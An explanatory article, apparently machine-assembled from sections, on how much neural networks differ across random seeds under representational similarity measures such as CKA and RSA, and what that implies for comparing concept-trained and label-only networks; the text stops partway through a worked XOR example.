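# How much networks trained on the same component labels differ from seed to seed, and what that means for comparing them with label-only networks

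## What is being compared, and how is the similarity of two networks scored?

A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a stack of layers to produce an output, such as a class label. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces one number per input, called its activation. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next layer, until the outputs are close to the targets in a set of examples. Ordinary training does not directly constrain the activations in the middle layers, so two networks can give the same answers with quite different activations. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience have developed a family of scores to measure this difference.

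These scores become interesting when a label depends on simpler facts. For example, a radiologist grades arthritis from a knee x-ray largely by looking for findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A network trained only on x-rays and grades may learn to detect these findings, or it may reach the grade some other way. One test is to train a second network directly on the spurs and the narrowing, then compare the two networks' internal representations. But the second network's representations also change when it is retrained with a different random seed, so a difference between the two networks means little until we know how much the second network varies across seeds.

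### Two components and a rule

As a small example, suppose every input is a picture of one shape with two yes-or-no components, $a$ (the shape is red) and $b$ (the shape is round). The four combinations are equally common. A rule determines the label from the components. Under AND, the label is 1 only if the shape is both red and round. Under XOR ("exclusive or"), the label is 1 if the shape is exactly one of the two.

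Under AND, each component alone helps predict the label, since a shape that isn't red must have label 0. Under XOR, neither component alone helps, because half of the red shapes have label 1 and so do half of the others. A network that learns AND doesn't have to distinguish the three combinations with label 0. A network that learns XOR has to respond to both colour and shape, but it could do so by recognising the four combinations as whole patterns, without any unit or direction that represents redness on its own.

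A label-only network trains on pictures and labels, without $a$ or $b$ as targets. Component-trained networks, which do have these targets, come in two forms.

The first form is the concept bottleneck network. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a composition $f(g(x))$, where $g$ maps the input $x$ to $k$ numbers, one per component, and $f$ maps those numbers to the label. Here $k=2$, and $f$ gets information about the picture only through the two predictions. An ordinary network can be turned into a concept bottleneck network by resizing one layer to $k$ units and adding a loss (a penalty for errors) that pulls each unit towards its own component. The paper applies this to knee x-rays, with 10 clinical findings as components, and to photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour.

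They trained $f$ and $g$ in three ways. Write $c_j^{(i)}$ for the true value of component $j$ in example $i$, $y^{(i)}$ for its label, $L_C$ for the loss on a component and $L_Y$ for the loss on the label. Independent training fits the two parts separately, with $g$ minimising $\sum_{i,j} L_C(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)})$ and $f$ minimising $\sum_i L_Y(f(c^{(i)}), y^{(i)})$. So $f$ learns from the true components but has to work with predicted ones afterwards, a mismatch that, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), tends to cost accuracy. Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way and then fits $f$ to the outputs of $g$, which removes the mismatch. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

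$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the components against the label. As $\lambda$ goes to 0 this becomes label-only training, and as it goes to infinity it approaches sequential training.

For anyone comparing the layers inside $g$, independent and sequential training come to the same thing, because the label never touches $g$ in either. Only joint training lets the label shape those layers. It also opens the door to leakage, where the component predictions carry information beyond the components themselves, as *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports. (The design of $f$ matters for the running case as well. Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer for the birds. That would suffice for AND, but no linear layer can compute XOR from two clean binary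 components, so an XOR bottleneck needs at least one hidden layer after it.)

The second form, which Koh and colleagues call the multitask model, has no bottleneck. A shared stack of layers feeds one output for each component, $a$ and $b$, and usually one for the label too. The label output takes its input directly from the shared layers, so editing the predicted value of $a$ does not change the predicted label.

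Accuracy doesn't distinguish these networks well. On the birds, Koh and colleagues report label errors of 17.5% for the label-only network, 19.9% for the jointly trained bottleneck and 16.2% for the multitask model. On the x-rays, the bottleneck networks did slightly better than the label-only one. Showing that the label-only network works differently inside would require examining its internals.

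### The argument from resemblance

The component-trained network serves as the reference because its training forced it to represent $a$ and $b$. If some layer of the label-only network arranges the same pictures in much the same way, the label-only network has probably learned $a$ and $b$ too, since the similarity would otherwise be an odd coincidence.

That inference relies on a reference network, which is one of many that the same training recipe (the data, targets, architecture and settings) could have produced. The seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, determines which one it produces. A cross-recipe similarity is the score between a label-only network and a component-trained one, and a same-recipe similarity is the score between two component-trained networks with different seeds. Neither score means much without the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that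 the cross-recipe similarity is 0.70 on a scale where 1 means identical. If the same-recipe similarity is also 0.70, the label-only network is no further from the reference than another component-trained network is. If the same-recipe similarity is 0.95, something besides the seed makes the label-only network differ from the reference.

There is also no outside standard to check the scores against. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), who benchmark 24 similarity measures in *ReSi*, call the lack of any general ground truth a crucial problem for the field. Part of their workaround uses the logic just described. They train networks in groups of five, with one recipe per group and a different seed for each network in it. A measure does well if it rates networks within a group as more alike than networks from different groups. In one test, the groups differ in how many training labels are random.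 In another, they differ in how reliably an artificial shortcut in the input predicts the label. The second test is closer to the present question because its groups differ in which features the networks use.

### What the seed controls, and what it doesn't

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists the sources of randomness in training. The starting weights are random, and so is the order of the examples, which is usually reshuffled on every pass through the data. Data augmentation alters each example at random, for instance by flipping or cropping a picture. Some networks also use dropout, which switches off random units during training. A seed can fix all of these, and giving each its own seed makes it possible to vary them one at a time.

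One source of variation between training runs has no seed and can only be turned on or off. Low-level libraries such as cuDNN, which carries out the arithmetic on graphics processors, typically run in a nondeterministic mode because it is faster. In this mode, the same operation on the same numbers can return slightly different results (the difference was 0.003% of the output in one test by Summers and Dinneen), so two runs with identical seeds and default settings can still produce different networks. Turning the mode off slows the operations by about 15%.

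Summers and Dinneen trained 100 small image classifiers for each source of randomness, such as the starting weights, while holding the other sources fixed. Every source alone produced nearly as much variability as all of them together. They then held everything fixed and changed one weight in the first layer by the smallest step that 32-bit numbers allow. After three passes through the data, the network's accuracy differed from the unaltered run's by 10.4 percentage points. By the end of training the two networks had almost the same accuracy, but over many such runs the one-bit change produced roughly as much variability as any other source. Summers and Dinneen attribute this to unstable training, which makes any disturbance grow to about the same size.

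*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports a similar result, at least for long training. Across 4,000 runs of 64 passes each, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.158% when only the starting weights varied and 0.160% when everything varied. In short training of four passes, the starting weights accounted for less of the spread: the standard deviation was 0.38% when only they varied and 0.45% when everything did.

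Giving the label-only network and the component-trained network the same starting weights would probably not cancel the seed's effect, so researchers would still need to measure it. The two networks have different training targets, so their weights diverge at the first update, and the instability of training then amplifies the difference. The evidence comes from small networks on standard benchmarks, and none of these studies tested this exact pairing.

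### Why units have no fixed counterparts

If two component-trained networks differ only in their seed, there is no reason to expect hidden unit 17 to respond to the same thing in both. Swapping units 17 and 42 in one network, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes, so which unit responds to what is an accident of the training run. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of similarity measures by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), assumes that the numbering of units is arbitrary, and most of the measures give the same score after any reordering.

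A layer's units can be linearly mixed as well as reordered, if the next layer's weights compensate. If a layer has activations $X$ and the next layer multiplies them by weights $W$, then replacing $X$ with $XA$ and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$ leaves the product unchanged for any invertible matrix $A$. In the running example, one network might have a unit for "red" and a unit for "round", while another has a unit for their sum and a unit for their difference. Both hold the same information, and a later layer can use either.

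Units in a concept bottleneck can be matched across networks because training ties each one to a named component, and the outputs of any network can be matched too. Units in earlier layers have no such fixed match, so the usual measures compare how whole layers arrange a set of inputs.

### The formulas

We run the same $n$ inputs through both networks and record one layer of each. This gives two matrices with one row per input and one column per unit: $X$, which is $n \times p_1$, and $Y$, which is $n \times p_2$. The two layers may have different widths, but row $i$ must belong to the same input in both. We then subtract each column's mean so that a unit's average activation does not affect the comparison.

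Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment, or CKA, for comparing networks. Its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}.$$

The superscript $\mathsf T$ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. Each entry of $Y^{\mathsf T}X$ is the dot product, over all the inputs, between one unit of the second network and one unit of the first, so the numerator adds up how strongly each pair of units, one from each layer, covaries. The denominator rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

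*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives an equivalent form that is easier to picture. Let $K_X=XX^{\mathsf T}$ be the $n\times n$ table of dot products between inputs as the first network represents them, which measures how similar any two inputs are in that network, and let $K_Y=YY^{\mathsf T}$ be the same table for the second. CKA is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables, divided by the product of their Frobenius norms. This is the cosine of the angle between the tables, and computing it doesn't require pairing units across the networks.

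Kornblith and colleagues also show that CKA weights each direction in a layer by how much the activations vary along it. If colour accounts for most of the variation in a layer and roundness for very little, the score mostly reflects colour, and two networks could represent roundness differently with little effect on the score.

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, comes from neuroscience, where researchers had to compare brain regions with each other and with computer models. The first step is a table of distances. For each pair of inputs $i$ and $j$, let $D_X(i,j)$ be the distance between rows $i$ and $j$ of $X$. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes the basic table: square, symmetric, and zero on the diagonal, because an input is at no distance from itself. Half of the off-diagonal entries are therefore duplicates. The second step writes the $n(n-1)/2$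 entries below the diagonal as one long list $v(D_X)$, does the same for the other network, and correlates the lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}\big(v(D_X),\,v(D_Y)\big).$$

With 1,000 inputs, each list has 499,500 entries. The score runs from −1 to 1. *Representational geometry* explains that comparing the tables avoids the need to match neurons or units across systems. RSA is a family of scores, since users can choose both the distance and the correlation. The original version computes the distance between two inputs from the Pearson correlation of their activations, and compares the lists with Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rank order of the entries.

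Three other measures are common. Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) finds weighted sums of units in one layer that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums in the other, then averages those correlations, giving more weight to the sums that account for more of the first layer's activity. The orthogonal Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating (and, if necessary, reflecting) one layer to fit the other as closely as possible, $\min_Q \lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F$, so a smaller value means the layers are more alike. Mutual nearest neighbours, the measure used in Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, finds the $k$ inputs closest to each input in each layer and averages the share that the two sets have in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that this measure captures only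 local neighbourhoods, not exact distances or the global layout.

### Which changes leave the score alone

The measures vary in which differences between two networks they ignore. The table follows the analyses by Kornblith and colleagues and in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, and assumes that nearest neighbours are found by straight-line distance. Plain canonical correlation (CCA), without PWCCA's weighting, is included for contrast.

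| Measure | Rotating a layer | Rescaling all units equally | Any invertible linear map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | same score | same score | score changes |
| RSA with straight-line distances | same score | same score | score changes |
| RSA with correlation distances | score changes | same score | score changes |
| Plain CCA | same score | same score | same score |
| PWCCA | score changes | same score | score changes |
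| Orthogonal Procrustes | same score | score changes, unless each layer is first scaled to norm 1 | score changes |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | same score | same score | score changes |

Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons against using plain CCA, which ignores any invertible linear map, even though a later layer can undo such a map. First, they prove that when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a measure that ignores all these maps gives the same score to every layer of full rank. Second, some of these maps affect training. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching a direction changes what the network learns. Rotation doesn't have this effect, because with the usual random starting weights, rotated activations lead to the same spread of training runs as unrotated ones. A change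 of seed alone can therefore produce a rotation, and a measure that counted rotation would lower the label-only network's similarity score for that difference.

Kornblith and colleagues supported this with a test across seeds. They trained ten image networks with the same ten-layer architecture from different starting weights, then checked whether each layer's most similar layer in another network was the one at the same depth, as it should be. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 11.1% for PWCCA. All the measures they tried did reasonably well on Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, so the failures may be partly specific to that kind of image network. Matching layers by depth is also a different task from detecting whether a layer holds $a$ and $b$.

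### The scores on AND and XOR

The two-component case is small enough to work out by hand. In this example, the reference layer has two noiseless units, one equal to $a$ and one equal to $b$, and there are many pictures of each combination. The next table gives the scores of other idealised layers against this reference. RSA here uses straight-line distances and Pearson's correlation.

| What the other layer holds | Linear CKA | RSA |
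| --- | --- | --- |
| $a$ and $b$, rotated | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $a$, $b$ and their AND | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| $a$, $b$ and their XOR | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| $a$ and $b$, with $b$ stretched tenfold | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| the AND label only | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| the XOR label only | 0.00 | 0.28 |

The first four layers all hold both components perfectly, yet their CKA ranges from 1.00 down to 0.71, so a score below 1 doesn't show that a component is missing. The last two layers hold only the label, and their score depends on the rule, because AND overlaps with its components and XOR doesn't. A network that had learned only the label would therefore look half-similar under AND and completely unrelated under XOR.

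The RSA of 0.28 for XOR is an artefact of the choice of pictures. It comes entirely from pairs of pictures that show the same combination, which are at distance zero in both layers. With only one picture of each combination, the score would be −1.

A layer with four units, one for each combination of colour and shape, represents whole patterns and has no unit for redness. Its CKA against the reference is 0.82 and its RSA is 0.95, the same as for the layer in the table with separate units for $a$, $b$ and their XOR. In both layers, any two combinations are equally far apart, so one layer is a rotated copy of the other and neither measure can distinguish them.

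## How different are two networks that differ only in their seed?

The difference between two networks trained with different seeds depends heavily on the layer and the measure. Published comparisons of the same layer in two networks that differ only in their seed range from almost no match to almost perfect agreement. Most of these results come from image classifiers trained only on labels, and some of the newer ones come from language models. None of the networks were trained on component labels, so the results don't directly measure how similar component-trained networks are from seed to seed. They do show which layers the seed affects most, and which measures make its effect look large or small.

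### Looking for the same units twice

The most literal way to compare two networks is to look for the same units in both. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each from different random starting weights. The architecture was close to AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers (which apply the same small filters all over the image) and three fully connected ones. The four networks had almost identical accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. The detailed results compare two of them.

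For each layer, Li and colleagues correlated the activations of every unit in one network with those of every unit in the other, counting each convolutional filter as one unit. They then paired the units in two ways. The first matched each unit with its most correlated counterpart, even if several units shared it. The second gave every unit its own partner and maximised the total correlation. Some units had counterparts with correlations close to 1, but many had no such counterpart even when sharing was allowed, as the middle column of this table shows.

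| Convolutional layer | Units with no counterpart correlated above 0.5 | Error when predicting units from the other network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17% | 0.170 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.372 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.434 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.478 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.484 |

Li and colleagues also describe the fifth layer as one of the best matched, which is hard to reconcile with the 75%. They concluded that networks share a core of features, while rarer features appear in some networks and not others. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also picks up nonlinear dependence, changed only one of the eight best pairs in the first layer.

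A unit without a counterpart may still carry information that the other network has. If a unit in one network equals the sum of $k$ uncorrelated units with equal variance in the other, its correlation with each of them is $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.45 for $k=5$. This unit would count as unmatched in the table, even though adding those $k$ units together reproduces it exactly.

To allow for this, Li and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other. A penalty pushed most of the weights to zero, so that each prediction used few units. A fairly good prediction took 4.7 units on average in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Predictions were poor in layers 3 to 5. Even without any penalty (last column of the table), the errors there were not much lower than with the heaviest penalty (0.48 to 0.50), which leaves the model little to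 predict with. Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the representations really differed or the fitting had failed. A mild penalty lowered the error in layer 4 from 0.478 to 0.423, which hints at a fitting problem, because a penalty only restricts what the model can do.

They also grouped units from both networks by how strongly they correlated, without fixing how many units each network contributed to a group. One group had four units from the first network and three from the second, all responding to green objects. They conclude that the networks learn common low-dimensional subspaces but span them with different basis vectors. In the running example, two networks might both represent colour, one with four units and the other with three, even if no unit in one matches a unit in the other.

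The strength of a feature also varied between networks. A second-layer unit responding to horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8 in one network, while similar units in two others averaged about 27. Differences like this can lower CKA even when two networks represent the same features, as stretching $b$ did in the running example.

### Counting every direction equally

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, replaced these separate techniques with a single definition. For each unit $v$, let $z_v$ be the list of its activations over many inputs. A set of units spans a subspace, which contains every weighted sum of their lists. A set $X$ from one network matches a set $Y$ from the other if each unit can be nearly reproduced from the opposite set:

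$$\mathrm{dist}\big(z_x,\mathrm{span}(z_Y)\big)\le\epsilon\,\lVert z_x\rVert \ \text{ for every } x\in X,$$

and likewise for every $y \in Y$. To find the largest match, the algorithm starts with all the units of both layers and strikes out any that the other side can't reproduce within the tolerance $\epsilon$. Each removal shrinks a subspace, which can cause further removals, so the algorithm repeats until nothing changes. The score is the share of units that survive.

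Wang and colleagues applied this to two families of image classifiers, VGG and ResNet, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. For each experiment, they trained five networks with different seeds and averaged the scores over all pairs. Most convolutional layers scored very low, and in deep networks the score was almost zero. Layers near the input scored higher, as did some near the output. They attributed this to the networks sharing images at the input and targets at the output. Even in those layers, they found hardly any small groups of units that matched on their own.

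This result is less surprising given how strict the measure is about each unit, even though it allows any linear mixing of units. A distance of $\epsilon$ means that the other network reproduces a share $1-\epsilon^2$ of the unit's squared activation, so at $\epsilon=0.5$ a unit can be matched only if that share is at least 75%. The measure also gives a unit that barely varies the same weight as one that dominates the layer.

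In the running example, two layers with a CKA of 0.82 get a score of 0. The reference layer has one unit for $a$ and one for $b$, and the other layer has one unit for each of the four combinations. Weighted sums of the four combination units give $a$ and $b$ exactly, but $a$ and $b$ reproduce at most two-thirds of any combination unit, which puts it at a distance of at least 0.58. At $\epsilon=0.5$ the algorithm therefore removes all four combination units, leaving $a$ and $b$ with nothing to match.

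Wang and colleagues ended their paper unsure whether the networks had learned different representations or subspace matching was the wrong measure.

### Agreement in the largest directions

The seed experiments by Kornblith and colleagues, published a year later, partly answer the question. CKA nearly always passed the layer-matching test, but the test only ranks layers by similarity, so a similarity of 0.6 at the right depth and 0.5 everywhere else would pass.

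In the same paper, the CKA between networks with different starting weights approached 1 as their layers were made wider, and early layers got close to 1 at smaller widths than later ones. The networks also tended to be more similar to others of their own width than to the widest network. The similarity between networks that differ only in their seed, measured at one width, therefore can't serve as the reference value at another.

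Kornblith and colleagues also found that the largest principal components of a layer, the directions along which its activations vary most, were similar in two networks with different starting weights. The remaining components were much less similar. In the last layer before the output, which had 64 units, the networks shared about ten dimensions, the same as the number of categories in the data.

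This makes the low scores from subspace matching less surprising. If ten directions out of 64 agree, a measure that weights every direction equally will give a low score, while CKA, which gives most of its weight to the large directions, will give a high one. Both scores can be correct for the same pair of networks. Anyone looking for a component therefore needs to know whether it lies along a large direction or a small one.

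### Inside the categories

Seeds also matter to neuroscientists, who often compare a single trained network with brain recordings. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) tested how risky it is to rely on one network. They trained ten networks for each of three architectures: two small convolutional networks, All-CNN-C and All-CNN-7, on CIFAR-10, and AlexNet on ImageNet. Networks with the same architecture differed only in their starting weights and were trained on the examples in the same order.

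They ran 1,000 test images through each network, 100 from each of ten categories, and compared all 45 pairs of networks per architecture with RSA. Their score is the squared correlation between the two networks' tables of distances, or the share of variance the tables have in common. The first layers were very similar, and agreement then fell with depth. The lowest values were 44% for All-CNN-C (a correlation of 0.66), 71% for All-CNN-7 (0.84) and 62% for AlexNet (0.79). AlexNet's lowest value was in the first fully connected layer, and agreement rose again to 84% in the layer before the output. The ten All-CNN-C networks nevertheless had accuracies within 1.5 percentage points of each other.

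Part of the drop comes from the choice of distance. The 44% was measured with correlation distances, which change when a layer rotates. With straight-line distances, the same layer of the same networks reached 74%. Mehrer and colleagues point out that straight-line distances also reflect how active the network is overall, which can mask finer differences, so the 74% isn't simply the more accurate figure. Agreement still fell with depth under every distance they tried.

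Mehrer and colleagues then averaged the activations over each category and compared only the distances between these averages. The shared variance in the last layer of All-CNN-C was 88%. Distances between images of the same category agreed about as poorly as the full table did. So two networks would place cats, trucks and ships in much the same arrangement, but the two cats closest together would differ between them. Mehrer and colleagues argue that this happens because the training target requires the network to separate the categories but doesn't specify the arrangement within each one.

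Components often vary within a category. Under the AND rule, for instance, the three combinations with label 0 form a single category. If the CIFAR-10 result carries over, label-only networks will differ most from seed to seed in how they arrange those three combinations. A researcher would look at that same arrangement for evidence that such a network has learned $a$ and $b$.

Other settings change the size of the seed effect. A dropout rate of 0.6 raised the shared variance in the last layer from 44% to 65%, although higher rates lowered it again. Agreement was highest after the first pass through the data and declined as the networks became more accurate. Changing the starting weights caused about as much disagreement as training on entirely different images of the same categories.

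Mehrer and colleagues conclude that neuroscientists should treat networks like participants in an experiment and study groups of them. If researchers compare only one network with a brain, a good or bad fit may be partly luck. The same applies when they compare a network with a component-trained one.

### What the choice of measure can hide

By 2021, researchers had measures that gave conflicting results on whether seeds matter much. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested these measures in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They argued that a good measure should change little when only the seed changes, and a lot when a layer loses information it needs.

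The seed test compared five pairs of BERT language models, each with 12 layers of 768 units. The two models in a pair differed in their seed. Under the PWCCA measure, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model. CKA did much better, placing the two layer 7s closer together than layer 7 was to layers 4 or 10 of the same model. The Procrustes distance fell between the two and could distinguish layers that were at least four or five apart.

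For the information test, they took the last layer of a BERT model and deleted its principal components one at a time, starting with the smallest. After each deletion they measured the distance between the altered layer and the original. They counted the change as detectable once this distance exceeded the typical distance between two networks trained from different seeds. They also trained a probe, a small model that reads a feature from the frozen activations, to tell whether a sentence was positive or negative. The probe was right 80% of the time on the intact layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

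| Measure | Components deleted before the damage exceeds the seed difference | Probe accuracy at that point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

A layer could therefore lose all but about 23 of its 768 dimensions, and more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing, and CKA would still show no more difference from the original than it shows for the same layer in a network trained from another seed.

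The two-component example shows why. Suppose a layer represents both $a$ and $b$, but its activations vary $r$ times as much with $b$ as with $a$. If we delete $b$ altogether, the CKA between the layer before and after is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^4}}.$$

With $r=1/2$ this is 0.97, and with $r=1/3$ it is 0.99. If two component-trained networks with different seeds had a CKA of 0.95, a layer with no trace of roundness could score higher. The Procrustes distance is more sensitive. For layers scaled to norm 1, its square ranges from 0 to 2 and is 0.21 at $r=1/2$.

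With PWCCA, almost any two networks look different, and scores vary widely between seeds, so a researcher may miss a real difference even after measuring how similar networks trained with the same recipe are. With CKA, a researcher may wrongly conclude that a label-only network has everything the reference has, because it can match the reference as well as another seed does while lacking a component that accounts for little of the variation.

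Ding and colleagues also found that their first assumption, that a good measure should ignore the seed, was too simple. They examined 100 BERT models that started from the same pretrained weights and were then trained with different seeds to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on sentence pairs designed so that a shortcut based on shared words would fail.

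The measures partly detected this. Ding and colleagues took the most accurate model on the difficult pairs as the reference and checked whether models further from it internally also had a larger gap in accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA, so some of the seed sensitivity that looked like a flaw in PWCCA reflected real differences in behaviour. But the correlations were at most 0.25 on two other difficult tests for models that varied in both their pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, and about 0.05 for 100 image classifiers tested on corrupted pictures.

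The spread from 0 to 60% means that a label-only network may learn the components with one seed and, with another, a shortcut that works equally well on the training data. A single label-only network therefore can't represent its training recipe any better than a single component-trained network can.

### Do the networks converge?

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from these results, sometimes from the same paper. In 2017 Raghu and colleagues introduced SVCCA, a version of canonical correlation that first discards the directions in which a layer's activations vary least. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) cites their work as evidence that networks with different starting weights are very similar, while Kornblith and colleagues cite it as evidence that the intermediate layers of such networks have little similarity.

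The survey's case for convergence is that early layers reliably learn similar features, wider networks agree more, and the angles between the representations of different inputs stay much the same from one training run to the next, even when the coordinates change. The sceptical reply is that two networks look alike only under measures that ignore rotations, give little weight to low-variance directions, or average over whole categories.

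We can check part of this reply against Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla's *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (2025), which compared dozens of vision models under three kinds of mapping from one network to another. The strictest only reorders the units, the next allows rotations and reflections, and the most flexible allows any linear map. For each kind, they found the best mapping and reported the correlation after applying it, so the three scores are on the same scale.

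Networks with the same architecture but different seeds agreed most in their early layers, and agreement fell with depth under all three mappings. Allowing rotations raised the scores well above those from reordering units alone, but allowing arbitrary linear maps, which can also stretch and shear a layer, added little. This supports using measures that ignore rotation, and makes it less likely that convergence appears only under very flexible comparisons. Scores from reordering alone were still clearly above chance, so individual units aren't entirely arbitrary. This fits the earlier finding that some units have near-perfect counterparts and many have none.

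Kapoor and colleagues also tracked the rotation-based score over the first ten passes through ImageNet. Nearly all of the eventual agreement appeared during the first pass, well before the networks were accurate. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this mainly to the shared images and architecture, whereas Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge because they approach the same good solution. The All-CNN-C results point in a similar direction to Kapoor's, since agreement between those networks peaked after the first pass and then declined.

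This makes resemblance to a component-trained network weaker evidence that a label-only network has learned components. The two networks usually have the same architecture and are trained on the same images. If these alone produce most of the agreement between seeds, they probably also produce a good part of the agreement between the two networks, whether or not the label-only network has learned any components.

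How similar two networks appear also depends on the test images. When Kapoor and colleagues repeated the comparison on 17 altered versions of ImageNet, the early layers agreed almost as well as before, but the deeper layers diverged further. The similarity between networks that differ only in their seed, if measured on ordinary photographs, would therefore be too high a standard for a comparison on unusual images.

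The evidence mostly favours convergence in early layers and in the largest directions of later layers, but much of the rest differs between seeds, as sceptics argue. A component that explains much of the variation in the images will probably be represented similarly across seeds, while one that explains little may not be, even if every network has learned it.

### Language models with many seeds

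Training a language model is expensive, so for a long time few researchers could study many seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended an existing family of models to ten seeds at each of five sizes, for a total of 50 training runs. The models are small by current standards, ranging from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

Accuracy was generally steady across seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes to detect seven features of text, such as parts of speech, sentiment and topic, in the models' representations. The probes' scores followed very similar paths across seeds. Equal scores show that the same information is available in each model, but two models can make it available in quite different geometries. The scores therefore don't establish van der Wal and colleagues' conclusion that the representations remain similar. The study also reports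 angles between subspaces, but those compare successive checkpoints of one run, not different seeds.

The models differed much more in their answers than in their accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time. The early peak may not reflect much learning, since van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models began by choosing the same wrong answers.

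Two of the ten runs at the largest size had sudden jumps in the training loss and lower final accuracy. Runs like these can distort an estimate of the seed effect based on only a few networks. With three seeds, one such run would affect two of the three pairs of networks.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared outputs more finely by measuring how much language models' probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) differed between seeds during training. At first, each model gave all tokens nearly equal probabilities. The models then converged sharply, diverged sharply, and slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. Predictions for frequent tokens and function words such as "the" converged more reliably than those for rare tokens and content words.

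The effect of size resembles the effect of width that Kornblith and colleagues found in image classifiers, although their result concerns layers and this one concerns outputs. Kappa and the difference in next-token probabilities don't measure similarity between layers, so these studies can't provide a same-recipe CKA for language models. But they are a reason not to assume that models with equal accuracy, or even equal probe scores, behave alike.

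### Starting weights or data order?

Few of these experiments separate the sources of randomness that a seed controls. Mehrer and colleagues did this most cleanly by keeping the order of the examples fixed, so new starting weights alone were enough to cause the drop to 44%. In the *PolyPythias* runs, the starting weights and the data order changed together. The training code also shuffled documents before cutting them into sequences, so models with different seeds didn't see the same sequences.

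The 100 BERT models that Ding and colleagues examined come closer to differing only in data order. They shared their pretrained weights, so their differences arose during fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning seed typically sets the starting weights of a new output layer as well as the order of the examples. None of these experiments compares the layers of networks that have identical starting weights and differ only in data order.

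The best guide for now is Summers and Dinneen's finding that varying any one source of randomness has nearly the same effect as varying them all. If that also holds for representations, fixing the data order would have made little difference to Mehrer and colleagues' figures, and a researcher who wants to measure same-recipe similarity can change the whole seed.

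## What does training on the components fix, and what does it leave to the seed?

Training affects a hidden layer only through the network's outputs. A component-trained network has more outputs to get right than a label-only one, so training constrains its layers more. How much more depends on how many units a layer has and how later layers use it. This is clearest in very small networks, where we can work out the scores by hand.

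### Two networks that compute XOR

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, describe two tiny networks that both compute XOR exactly and yet have very different hidden layers. Each has two hidden units. In network A, one unit is on when at least one condition holds (OR) and the other when both hold (AND), and subtracting the second from the first gives XOR. In network B, each unit recognises one of the two combinations that make XOR true, and adding them gives XOR. With red and round as the two conditions, the activations are:

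| Shape | Network A (OR, AND) | Network B (red only, round only) | Output of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither red nor round | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| round only | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| red only | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| red and round | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Four shapes make six pairs, and these are the squared distances between them:

| Pair | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| neither, and red and round | 2 | 0 |
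| red only, and round only | 0 | 2 |
| each of the other four pairs | 1 | 1 |

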